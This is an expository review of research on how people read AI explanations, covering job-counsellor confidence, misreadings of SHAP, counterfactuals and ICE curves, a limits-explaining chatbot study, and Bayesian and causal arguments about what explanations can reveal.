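In the 2022 analysis, the researchers also used a second measure of beliefs, which depends less on the model's rating. They looked for features that led counsellors to change the rating. Counsellors tended to raise it for groups including people from outside the EU or from Portuguese-speaking African countries, people who had left school after ninth grade, and people without a personal employment plan. They tended to lower it for former students, college graduates and people looking for a first job.

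At first sight, these results better support the idea of inflated confidence. When counsellors raised the rating, the explanation increased confidence by 0.181 if it listed at least two of the features that usually led them to raise it. If it listed none, confidence fell by 0.087. When they lowered the rating, the explanation reduced confidence either way, by 0.024 with two or more matches and by 0.127 with none. The evidence for a difference in these lowered cases is weaker. It was significant in the researchers' randomisation test, but only at the 10 percent level in their regression.

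The matches counted here can include disagreements with the model. Under a low rating, the screen listed only features that had lowered the person's risk. A counsellor who raised such a rating because of a listed feature disagreed with the model about that feature, yet the case counts as agreement. Medium ratings came with both features that raised risk and features that lowered it, so some of those matches were real. But part of the 0.181 may come from counsellors who saw where they thought the model had gone wrong and overruled it with more conviction. This would be a sensible use of an explanation if they were right, and it is close to the opposite of confirmation bias.

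Looking only at overruled cases is also a problem because an explanation can change which ratings a counsellor overrules. If it leads her to drop changes she was unsure about, her average confidence in the remaining changes will be higher, even though she didn't become more confident in any single decision.

### An explanation the counsellors disagreed with

Whether college education counts as a match or a conflict depends on the definition of a match. In 2022 the researchers counted it as a match when it was on the list and a counsellor lowered the rating, but in 2024 they used it as their example of a conflict.

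The researchers compared two regressions, both limited to the centres without explanations so that the SHAP lists could not have influenced the result. The first was used to identify the features that went with the model's high ratings, and the second to identify the features that led counsellors to change a rating. College education was the only feature on which the results clearly conflicted. The model associated it with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, but counsellors tended to lower the ratings of graduates, presumably because they thought a degree makes it easier to find work.

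For the 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk, Wan and colleagues then checked the counsellors' final ratings against the candidates' employment records, collected in December 2021. Compared with similar cases at centres where counsellors saw no explanation, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower when the explanation did not mention college. It was a further 10.4 points lower when the explanation mentioned college, for a total loss of about 14 points.

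The effects on confidence depended on what the counsellor did next. Putting college on the list raised confidence by 0.171 among counsellors who kept the high rating. Among those who changed it, a further effect of −0.331 turned this into a reduction. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of an explanation in each situation:

| Counsellor's decision | College on the list | Accuracy, in percentage points | Confidence |
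|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | −2.4 | −0.006 |
| Kept the high rating | Yes | −7.3 | +0.165 |
| Changed the rating | No | +2.3 | +0.102 |
| Changed the rating | Yes | −19.2 | −0.058 |

Confidence fell in the group whose accuracy fell most, the counsellors who overruled the model after seeing college on the list. More worryingly, counsellors who kept the rating after seeing college on the list became surer while their accuracy apparently fell. The estimated loss of 7.3 points is roughly two standard errors from zero, so it is borderline even if every case counts as independent evidence. This mismatch is the clearest sign of unwarranted confidence in either analysis, and it came from an explanation that contradicted counsellors' beliefs. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation reduced counsellors' confusion. Another possibility is that counsellors who saw a reason they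 found implausible kept a high rating only if they had other strong grounds for it.

That possibility is hard to exclude because counsellors are right when they keep a correct high rating or change an incorrect one. An explanation can therefore affect accuracy among the kept ratings, or among the changed ones, only by altering which ratings counsellors keep and which they change. The loss of 19 points means that counsellors who saw college on the list were worse at choosing which high ratings to overrule.

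Counsellors had been fairly good at it, at least for graduates. At the centres without explanations, overruling a high rating made a counsellor about 43 points less accurate than keeping it, but only about 16 points in cases where an explanation would have listed college. Their belief about graduates apparently contained some truth, or they used it together with other facts about the person. Wan and colleagues propose that the explanation drew attention to college and away from those other facts, so that counsellors gave college too much weight. The data fit this account, though the experiment did not record what counsellors looked at. The researchers also say that such a conflict could improve decisions where people know something the model does not, but that an organisation cannot tell in advance whether it will.

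The finding concerns only one feature and only the high ratings. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that, across the whole trial, explanations had a small positive effect on confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. The average effect can be close to zero even when there is a large loss for some graduates, and a manager who looked only at the average would have had no reason to remove the explanations.

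The pandemic makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Counsellors rated people between October 2019 and June 2020, so nearly everyone's twelve months overlapped with the disruption that began in March 2020. Both the model and the counsellors had learned from earlier years. Centres with and without explanations all went through the pandemic, and the regressions adjust for the quarter in which a person registered, which partly protects the comparison between them. The comparison would still be misleading if the pandemic affected graduates near the three centres with explanations differently from graduates near the other three, for example because the local employers were in different industries.

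### How much six job centres can prove

With so few centres, local differences of this sort threaten all the experiment's findings. The researchers assigned explanations to whole centres because technical limits prevented them from doing so for individual counsellors. There are only 20 ways to pick three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled the centres, as the original draw did, could not give a one-sided p-value below 1 in 20, however large the effect. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance alone.) Wan and colleagues instead reshuffled individual cases and reported p-values below 0.01. Their test treats every case as separate evidence, although hundreds of cases came from the same counsellor and thousands from the same office.

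They had two answers to this concern. First, counsellors in the two groups of centres did not differ significantly in age, education, length of service or gender, although they did differ in how many candidates they saw per month. Second, the effect grew as the difference in matches grew, so differences between the centres could explain it only if they followed the same pattern. The second argument is fair, but a small coincidence could produce that pattern. If staff at one or two of the centres with explanations had always been less confident in unusual cases, the results would look much the same. Confidence ratings from before the trial could have ruled this out, but they report none.

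A Swiss experiment shows that a better design is possible. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg, who handled 3,183 job seekers in 2013 and 2014. Each caseworker saw the predicted length of unemployment for a randomly chosen half of her cases, so differences between offices or caseworkers could not produce the result. She also had to record her own prediction first, so the researchers did not have to infer what she believed.

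The Swiss caseworkers saw predictions without explanations, so the study can't confirm or refute the Portuguese-language one. But it suggests another reason why agreement might matter. Caseworkers put more effort into people whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly, especially when they had expected the same. Arni and Körtner attribute this to concern for reputation, since supervisors who know that a case was supposed to be easy will blame the caseworker if it drags on. Counsellors whose superiors can compare their ratings with a model's might have similar worries, which could affect how confident they say they are.

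Finally, both analyses measured only confidence. Counsellors did not say how well they understood the model or the candidate, and nobody tested whether they could predict the model's next rating.

### Similar experiments

No one appears to have repeated the job centre experiment. The closest thing to a replication is a pair of studies on how people's beliefs change, reported in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023). One measured those beliefs directly by having 153 German property professionals state how much a flat's location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters each raised or lowered the asking price per square metre. Some then estimated prices with no help, others with an AI model's predictions, and others with both the predictions and SHAP scores. Afterwards everyone stated their beliefs again.

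Experts who had seen SHAP scores changed their beliefs by about €299 on average, compared with about €165 in the other two groups. A SHAP score influenced an expert's later belief about 50 percent more when it had the same sign as the earlier belief than when the signs differed. This difference did not appear for beliefs that experts had held with little confidence, as would be expected if the cause were confirmation bias, which is strongest for entrenched beliefs.

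The other study by Bauer and colleagues shows how a confirming explanation can lead to worse decisions. The 607 lay participants decided whether to lend money to strangers based on ten traits of each borrower and, part of the time, an AI prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Half of the design added explanations from LIME, a feature attribution method similar to SHAP. Participants already distrusted very competitive borrowers, and the explanations listed competitiveness as a strong reason against repayment. When the model predicted that the most competitive borrowers would repay, participants who saw explanations refused to lend in 46.5 percent of cases, compared with 21.2 percent without explanations. Overall, participants made the profitable choice in 57.5 percent of decisions with explanations and 63.1 percent without.

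The effects of confirmation also lasted, as participants kept giving extra weight to competitiveness after the explanations disappeared. The explanations had also shown them that agreeableness, the trait they relied on most, hardly affected the predictions. They relied on it less while the explanations were on screen, then returned to their old habit. These results support the proposed mechanism more strongly than the job centre results do, because Bauer and colleagues assigned individuals at random and knew what the property experts believed beforehand. But they found an effect on beliefs and decisions, which does not show that a matching explanation makes people more confident about the case in front of them.

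A study of Dutch police found no sign of that. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, asked 124 officers where they would wait for fleeing suspects in scenarios such as a robbery of a cash machine. A mock AI system recommended either the place that officers would normally choose or a less obvious one, with or without a sentence of explanation. Officers trusted the system more when it agreed with them. Explaining the advice made no significant difference to their trust:

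| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched the officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

If anything, the explanations helped where officers disagreed, the reverse of the pattern in the job centres. With only 294 answers, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The two studies also defined agreement differently. Selten and colleagues varied whether the advice was familiar, while Wan and colleagues recorded whether the reasons were familiar. A person can easily accept a rating but find its reasons odd, or accept the reasons but find the rating odd.

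*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, reports a similar pattern for trust. Explanations had little effect on trust when users expected the system's decisions, but moderately detailed explanations raised it when the decisions were surprising. Perhaps people who already agree with a decision have little use for an explanation. That would fit the increase of only 0.034 for matching explanations in the job centres.

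Agreement can also affect confidence in the opposite way to that seen in the job centres. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed themselves and then heard a voice assistant confirm or contradict them. Confirmation made them more confident, but contradiction did not lower their confidence by a comparable amount, although many of them gave up their own diagnosis. Here, too, the agreement was about the answer, not the reasons for it.

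Some experiments find that explanations raise people's confidence regardless of their prior beliefs. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 percent. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), where people judged news articles for political bias, confidence rose after an AI model's explanation even when the model's label was wrong. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested for confirmation bias in people who stuck to their first judgement after reading an explanation. Their confidence generally rose slightly, by about the same amount for every kind of explanation. Explanations may therefore create unwarranted confidence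 whether or not they match prior beliefs, and a study that sorts cases by agreement with those beliefs can miss this part of the effect.

### From job centres to bail hearings

Wan and colleagues argue that their result extends to bail hearings, though they have no data on judges or defendants. They write that if a judge's mental model agrees with the causes an explanation seems to give, she could have an illusion of understanding and a relative gain in confidence that the evidence may not justify. They add that her prior beliefs would then be mixed into the decision, making it harder to audit.

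The argument is somewhat persuasive because the judge's position resembles the counsellor's. Both receive a rating and a short list of reasons, both make the final decision, and the counsellors got no feedback on whether their ratings turned out to be right. But the four averages in the table apply most directly to the judge. Based on those averages, a judge who reads "because of two missed court dates" would be hardly more confident than if she had seen the score alone. She would lose confidence if she saw a reason she had never connected with missing court, and she might look at the file again.

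In an experiment on parole, a decision closer to hers, neither AI advice nor explanations significantly changed people's confidence. Participants in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) decided whether to grant parole on their own, with AI advice, and with both AI advice and explanations about fairness. Their average confidence was 16.60 alone, 16.36 with the advice and 16.46 with the explanations. The analysis of confidence did not separate explanations that agreed with a participant's beliefs from those that did not, so a rise in one group and a fall in the other could have cancelled out.

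## What people infer that an explanation does not say

The job centre trial recorded how confident counsellors were, but not what they thought the list of features meant. Researchers who have asked readers what an explanation means find that most understand the displayed facts fairly well, but then draw conclusions that the explanation does not support.

Suppose the judge sees the full feature attribution, in which the defendant's risk is 40 percent, including 8 points added for being 22. She wonders what his score would be if he were 40 years old. The attribution doesn't tell her, because the 8 points are relative to the whole mix of ages in the records. But she may assume that they are a penalty for youth, and conclude that without it he would score 32. The model might also subtract points for being 40, which would put his score below 32. Since she never noticed her assumption, she thinks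 her answer came from the explanation.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes this process and calls such explanations "leaky". The word comes from programming, where an abstraction leaks if the programmer has to know the details it hides. An explanation leaks when readers cannot tell what follows from it without knowing how the software produced it. Whether it leaks depends on the reader's question. The same attribution is enough for a judge who only wants to know which feature added the most points.

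### Nine people and a credit model

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. Each considered the case of Alex, who had applied for a higher credit limit. A neural network had given him 31 points out of 100, and he needed 50. The network used six features, including his on-time payment rate, his number of past loans and the share of his available credit he had used.

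Participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: a SHAP feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation with the smallest changes needed for approval, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which showed how his score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. They answered four questions from each explanation alone and described their reasoning. The table shows which questions each explanation could answer and, in brackets, how many participants inferred an answer that the explanation could not support.

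| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No (7) | No (9) |
| Did Alex's current value of a feature raise or lower the score? | Yes | No (4) | No (6) |
| If that feature alone increased, would the score rise or fall? | No (4) | No (1) | Yes |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | No (3) | Yes | Yes |

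Participants generally did well where the table has a "Yes". Where it has a "No", they made an unsupported inference in 34 of 63 possible cases, and Xuan and colleagues report that participants rarely concluded that the information was missing. All nine participants also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. Michael Chromik and colleagues had earlier seen people similarly generalize from one case to the whole model when using feature attributions.

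One "Yes" in the table is doubtful. To work out how Alex could reach 50, participants added up the gains from several ICE curves, and the researchers accept this as a correct reading. But each curve holds the other features fixed, so adding the gains is valid only if the features do not interact, and in a neural network they can. The true number of unsupported inferences may therefore be higher.

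### Two mistakes, step by step

Four participants used the feature attribution to decide whether to raise or lower a feature. One saw three negative contributions and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But as the example from Kumar and colleagues showed, a feature's contribution does not show which way to change it. The participant's rule is probably right for his on-time payment rate, but applying it to the share of credit he has used would probably lead him to borrow more when borrowing is what lowered his score.

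The opposite rule would also be unreliable. Suppose a model gives higher scores to applicants with about six past loans than to those with far fewer or far more. The number of past loans could contribute −5 to the scores of both an applicant with two loans and an applicant with ten, although another loan would raise the first applicant's score and lower the second's.

Seven participants made a different mistake with the counterfactual. They assumed that the features it listed were the most important ones for the original score. Suppose an applicant scores 46 and needs 50, and that the model simply adds up the effects of her features:

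| | On-time payment rate | Share of credit used |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 30 percentage points too low | 3 percentage points too high |
| Effect of each percentage point | 0.5 | 2 |
| Contribution to her score | −15 | −6 |
| Change needed to gain 4 points | 8 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The counterfactual includes her credit use because that is the smaller change, although her payment record lowered her score by more than twice as many points. A feature appears in a counterfactual because a small change in it can change the score a lot, and it may have contributed little to the original score.

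Four participants also inferred that if a feature has to rise for an applicant to get approved, it must have lowered her score before. But if her payment rate is already above average, it contributes positively to her score, and raising it further may still be the easiest way to get approved. Like these lay participants, judges have also misread counterfactuals.

### Why more explanations did not help

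In the second part of the interview, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Many kept using the explanation they found most intuitive, and either took the others as confirmation or ignored them. This suggests that their earlier mistakes were not due only to each explanation being incomplete.

One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves and, when the attribution seemed to agree, took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another concluded that Alex's number of loans had raised his score because it was at the peak of its curve and did not appear in the counterfactual. A third could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution and relied on the curves alone. Xuan and colleagues see confirmation bias here, as Wan and colleagues did among the job counsellors, but here people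 were protecting a belief about how a chart works.

Participants then chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot matched each question to a suitable explanation, ran the calculation and displayed the result. It did not mention that the participant's original explanation could not answer the question. One participant was confused because the ranking of features for all applicants differed from the ranking for Alex. Another read about feature attribution and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. A third insisted on using ICE curves to judge importance, because they showed both Alex's current position and the effect of changes. The chatbot gave these participants the right information but did not tell them that their assumption was wrong.

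Nine interviews can show how people reason, but not how common a mistake is. The questions may also have encouraged guessing, because a person who is asked "which three features had the biggest impact" may well name three out of politeness.

### A chatbot that points out the limits

Xuan and colleagues addressed both problems in an online experiment with 316 people, who could always choose the answer "cannot tell from this explanation". Half of them worked with feature attributions and half with ICE curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

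- **Explanation only:** the explanation came with a brief note on what it communicates.
- **Limits:** a chatbot answered questions about the explanation. If a question went beyond it, the chatbot gave the reason why the explanation could not answer it.
- **Limits and alternative:** the chatbot gave the same reason and then displayed another explanation that could answer the question.

For example, a person looking at an ICE curve might ask which feature mattered most. Both chatbots would reply that the curve shows the effect of changing one feature at a time, so it cannot rank features. The fuller version, the Explanation Navigator, would then show a feature attribution.

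Everyone first studied two sample applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation could answer four of these questions. For the other six, "cannot tell" was correct, and people chose it this often:

| | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
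| Limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits and alternative | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences between conditions are statistically significant. The first row also shows that people read too much into explanations even when they can easily decline to answer. Ticking answers at random would probably have done better than 16.4 percent, since most of these questions had only three or four options.

People using the fuller chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer, improving from 67.6 to 80.4 percent for feature attributions and by 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves. If the chatbot had raised their scores on the other questions only by teaching them to tick "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on these.

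Part of the gain over the explanation-only condition may come from extra time and different instructions. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without one. They also got instructions to find out what the explanation "can or cannot provide", with suggested questions about its limits. The comparison between the two chatbots is cleaner, because both groups got the same instructions and took almost equally long. Displaying a suitable alternative added 16 percentage points for feature attributions and 26 for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between two explanations helps people see what each is for. They cite research finding that people give up a misconception more readily if they learn why it is wrong and also get a correct replacement.

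The experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, one that shows a suitable explanation without mentioning the limits of the first one, so the evidence that such a chatbot fails still comes from nine interviews. People also took the test right after using the chatbot and made no decisions with what they had learned, so they may forget it or may not apply it in real work. Even with the fuller chatbot, they gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The chatbot also made mistakes, choosing the right tool for 83 of the 100 user questions the researchers sampled.

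Ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly between the conditions. People who missed most of its limits found it about as easy as people who had learned them, so they could not tell from their sense of understanding that they had missed anything. With feature attributions, people who learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people who had never heard of them did. A company that judges its explanations by user ratings would have some reason to leave the limits out.

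### Easy explanations and over-reading

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, reported that people read too much into the explanations they find easiest to understand. They tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of models that estimated the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to know exactly how they worked, so every explanation was faithful and any misreading came from the reader.

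For each of four explanations, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it did not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". On the statements that the explanation settled, they were right in:

- 85 percent of cases with a map of how the prediction changes with two features
- 68 percent with a chart of how important each feature is to the model as a whole
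- 53 percent with a counterfactual
- 50 percent with the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree

When the counterfactual explanation did not settle whether a statement was true, participants correctly chose "cannot infer" 39 percent of the time. They did so significantly less often with each of the other three explanations.

Xuan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that highly comprehensible explanations are the most misleading. That fits the map and the importance chart, which people understood well and often read too much into, and the counterfactual, which they understood poorly but read too much into less often. It fits the full model less well, because people understood it worst of all and still read too much into it more often than they did with the counterfactual. Understanding an explanation seems neither to cause people to read too much into it nor to protect them from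 doing so, since participants who did well on the settled statements did not do significantly better or worse on the open ones.

Some of the unsupported answers may have come from what participants already believed. One test statement about the importance chart was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows how heavily the model relies on each feature, but not whether raising a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Many people already believe that a high body mass index leads to diabetes, so participants could have answered "true" from that belief and thought the chart supported it. The study did not ask what participants believed beforehand, so this is a guess. Even if "true" is the correct answer, a participant who reached it this way did not learn it from the chart.

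Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. On the open statements, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who correctly answered "cannot infer". This reversal was statistically significant for the importance chart and the full model, but not for the other two explanations. It is partly to be expected, since anyone who chooses "cannot infer" is admitting to not knowing something. Still, a reader's confidence, though a fair guide to what the explanation shows, is a poor guide to what it leaves out.

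### Whether training removes the problem

Participants with a background in science or technology were better at reading what the explanations contained, but not significantly better at recognising what was missing. Hardly any of them knew much about machine learning, though. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied people who build prediction models for a living.

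Researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants had SHAP charts, and others had charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can inspect it directly. The researchers had introduced flaws into the data. For instance, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the predictions jump at age 38.

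Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed the issue. One participant wrote that the value 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income, adding "not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the task's six issues but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, all of whom had access to a tutorial. They asked what the score axis in an explanation of a single prediction represents. Only 5.6 percent described it accurately, and 16.4 percent were partly accurate. Another 23.4 percent repeated the label on the axis, though some may have known more than they wrote. The remaining 54.6 percent did not understand it, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

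About half of those surveyed saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These data scientists were less confident that the model was reasonable but, on average, no less willing to deploy it. One of them read a rearranged chart as showing that a college education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white go with a high income, and found that this "makes actual sense". Another, who saw the genuine charts, defended a higher prediction for widowed people by saying that they are more likely to inherit. The charts did not contain that reason. The data scientist supplied it from an everyday notion of cause, much as Jacovi and colleagues would expect.

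Data scientists who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience were also more reluctant to deploy the model. Respondents who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). We can't tell from the survey whether experience improved accuracy, since careful people may be more likely to stay in the field. If it did, it made misreading less common but did not eliminate it.

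Later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added interactive elements to such tools, a common way to encourage more deliberate thinking, and found that they did not help. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5 percent treated explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome. One paper, for example, took SHAP scores as a sign of which smartphone features customers prefer.

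The rate was 16.1 percent in the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54 percent in the rest. Stricter review or better training may explain the difference, but Wang and colleagues tested neither. In some papers, the researchers may have written "raises sales" when they meant "raises the model's estimate of sales". A manager who reads the paper for advice cannot tell such loose wording from a mistaken belief.

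## When a plausible explanation is good evidence

Readers in several of these studies accepted an explanation because it made sense to them, which can be reasonable. For example, a driver who knows her brake pads are old has good reason to believe a mechanic who blames them for the squealing. When an explanation of a model's output matches a judge's beliefs, whether she should become more confident depends on how often it would also match if the model were wrong.

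### How much a match should count

Suppose the model is right in 70 percent of cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that it is right when the explanation matches:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{match}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

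Counts make this easier to follow. Out of 1,000 cases, the model is right in 700 and wrong in 300. The table shows how many of each come with a matching explanation under three assumptions:

| How often explanations match | Right, with a match | Wrong, with a match | Chance that the model is right, given a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of right cases, 60% of wrong cases | 420 | 180 | 70% |
| 60% of right cases, 40% of wrong cases | 420 | 120 | 78% |
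| 60% of right cases, 80% of wrong cases | 420 | 240 | 64% |

In the first row, the explanation should not change the judge's confidence. In the second, a match is evidence, but it raises her confidence by only eight points. The third row applies to a model that makes most of its mistakes in cases that look ordinary. One such case is the defendant who missed two court dates because he was in hospital. The explanation of his score fits the judge's experience, but the score is too high.

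Only the ratio between the two match rates matters. Rates of 90 and 60 percent give the same 78 percent as rates of 60 and 40, so a system's explanations are not more informative just because they nearly always sound right.

If a match should raise her confidence, a mismatch has to lower it. In the second row, the model is right in 280 of the 460 cases without a match, or 61 percent. The two changes can differ in size. If explanations failed to match in only 4 percent of right cases and 10 percent of wrong ones, a match would raise the probability that the model is right from 70 to 71 percent, and a mismatch would lower it to 48. The job counsellors' confidence also rose very little after a match and fell much more after a rare complete mismatch, which could have been sensible if the model was wrong more often in those cases.

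To know which row she is in, the judge needs the match rate among both wrong and right outputs, and her screen shows neither. Her daily experience will hardly help, because she would see matching explanations in 60 percent of all cases in the first row and 54 percent in the second. To estimate these rates, someone would have to record whether each explanation matched her beliefs before the outcome was known, then sort the cases by whether the model turned out to be right. With 25 wrong outputs on record, the estimated match rate among them would typically be off by about 10 points, so even the difference between 60 and 40 percent would be hard to establish. The record would also have to exclude cases in which she detained the defendant, because no one learns whether the score was right.

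She might at least ask why the explanation matches. If she and the model both learned from the same old court records, their agreement adds little, just as two newspapers don't confirm each other if both copied the same agency report. A match is also weak evidence if someone selected the explanation to please her. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses "explanation hacking", in which developers use the flexibility of these methods to show only explanations that users find agreeable. Explanations chosen this way would match about equally often whether the model was right or wrong, as in the first row.

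### The three kinds of understanding in formal terms

Bayes' rule takes the match rates as given. A more basic question is whether an explanation computed from a model can carry any information about that model's mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that it cannot for a reader who knows nothing about the task.

They start from three functions, which correspond roughly to the three things the judge might understand:

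| Function | What it gives for a case X | For the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Task decision boundary, f | The true outcome, Y | Whether this defendant would miss court |
| Model decision boundary, g | The model's output, Ŷ | Whether the model rates him high-risk |
| Model error, z | Z, which is 1 if Y and Ŷ differ and 0 if they agree | Whether the rating is wrong |

The closer a person's approximation of each function is to the real one, the better she understands it. Chen and colleagues looked at 32 papers that tested people's understanding of models and found that every quantitative test of behaviour concerned at least one of the three functions. Understanding the first function, f, is narrower than understanding why defendants miss court. A clerk who always guessed correctly which defendants would turn up would understand f perfectly, even if he had no idea of their reasons.

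Chen and colleagues then connect these quantities in a causal diagram. An arrow runs from the facts of the case, X, through g to the model's output, Ŷ. A dashed line joins X to the true outcome, Y, because the argument does not depend on which causes which. Arrows run from Y and Ŷ to Z. A second set of points represents the person's estimates of Y, Ŷ and Z. These estimates depend on X and on H, her knowledge and intuitions about the task. H, which can be mistaken, might include the belief that older people reoffend less.

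The diagram doesn't specify how her three estimates affect one another. She might first decide what the defendant will do and infer from that whether the model is wrong, or first judge the model and then decide what the defendant will do. To settle such questions, Chen and colleagues introduce an operator called "show". Show(Ŷ) means that the person sees the model's output. It adds an arrow from the real output to her estimate of it and removes all other arrows into that estimate, so her estimate equals the output. Unlike "do", the usual operator in causal diagrams, which sets a variable to a chosen value, "show" can add arrows and replace ambiguous lines with definite ones.

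What remains for her to work out depends on whether she sees the output and whether she already knows the right answer:

| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the right answer, as when sorting articles by topic | She has to guess the output | She can see whether the model is wrong |
| She does not, as when predicting reoffending | She has to guess the output, the outcome and the error | She knows the output but not whether it is right |

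The judge's case belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. The score already tells her what the model concluded about this defendant, so to be useful, an explanation would have to help her see whether the score is wrong.

### Why the explanation cannot reveal the error by itself

The first theorem shows that if a person can't see the model's output, an explanation derived from the model can help her guess it. The second shows that if she can see the output, an explanation derived only from the model cannot improve her knowledge of the outcome or of the model's error beyond what the output provides.

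If two defendants have identical files, the model gives them the same score and the software gives them the same explanation, even if one returns to court and the other flees. The explanation cannot distinguish them because the software computes it from the file and the model, which are the same for both.

The proof uses d-separation, a rule for telling from a diagram which variables are independent. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. A known variable in the middle of a path blocks it, unless two arrows meet at that variable. A variable where two arrows meet blocks the path as long as it is unknown. One path from the explanation to the outcome Y runs through X, which blocks it because the judge knows X. The other runs back to g, then through Ŷ and Z to Y. The proof treats g as known, which blocks this path, and Z also blocks it because two arrows meet there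 and Z is unknown. So the explanation contains no further information about Y or Z.

Even a reader with full knowledge of the model would learn nothing more about the defendant from the explanation, and without knowledge of the task she could do no better than follow the model's output. A real judge is in a weaker position because she doesn't know g. Chen and colleagues conclude that, on a task like the judge's, a person and a model together can outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person brings relevant knowledge.

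They illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language. Software highlights the word "basketball" in an article that a model has filed under sports. The alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with this label, but it still doesn't know what sport is and can't tell when the label is wrong.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The software derives the explanation from the model alone, without using any record of the model's mistakes.
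- The output is the best prediction the model can give, so the explanation does not contain a better one.
- The case is a new one, independent of the data that trained the model.
- The reader makes rational use of all the information she has.

The second assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose a model is right in 85 percent of clear cases and 55 percent of borderline ones, but outputs only a label, "high" or "low". Even the alien could infer that a label is unreliable from an explanation in which the reasons for and against nearly cancel out, provided it knew that models err more often near the borderline. Following the label would still be the best guess, so the alien would not make more correct decisions, but it would know which ones to have checked. Chen and colleagues set out the argument mainly for models that give plain labels, though they say that it can also be read in terms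 of probabilities. The exception matters less to a judge who sees the risk score itself, because the score already shows how close the case is to the borderline.

### What the reader has to contribute

An explanation can still help a reader who knows something about the task, because she can check it against what she knows. Chen and colleagues describe two ways she might find a problem. She may recognise that a feature is irrelevant or improper, as when a prediction of reoffending relies on race. Or she may see that a feature pushes the prediction in the wrong direction. If she knows that more educated people tend to reoffend less, she has reason to doubt a high risk score that the explanation attributes to a university degree.

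Both judgements depend on how much the reader knows. Chen and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. They first present this as something a sensible reader would reject, but later explain why the word is a useful clue. Paid writers had produced the fake reviews for hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed the explanation as implausible would have overruled a model that was often right. The job counsellors who saw college education listed as a risk may have made the same kind of mistake.

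In terms of Bayes' rule, relevant knowledge makes a match more common among right outputs than among wrong ones. The theorem shows that a reader needs such knowledge, but not that any particular judge has it.

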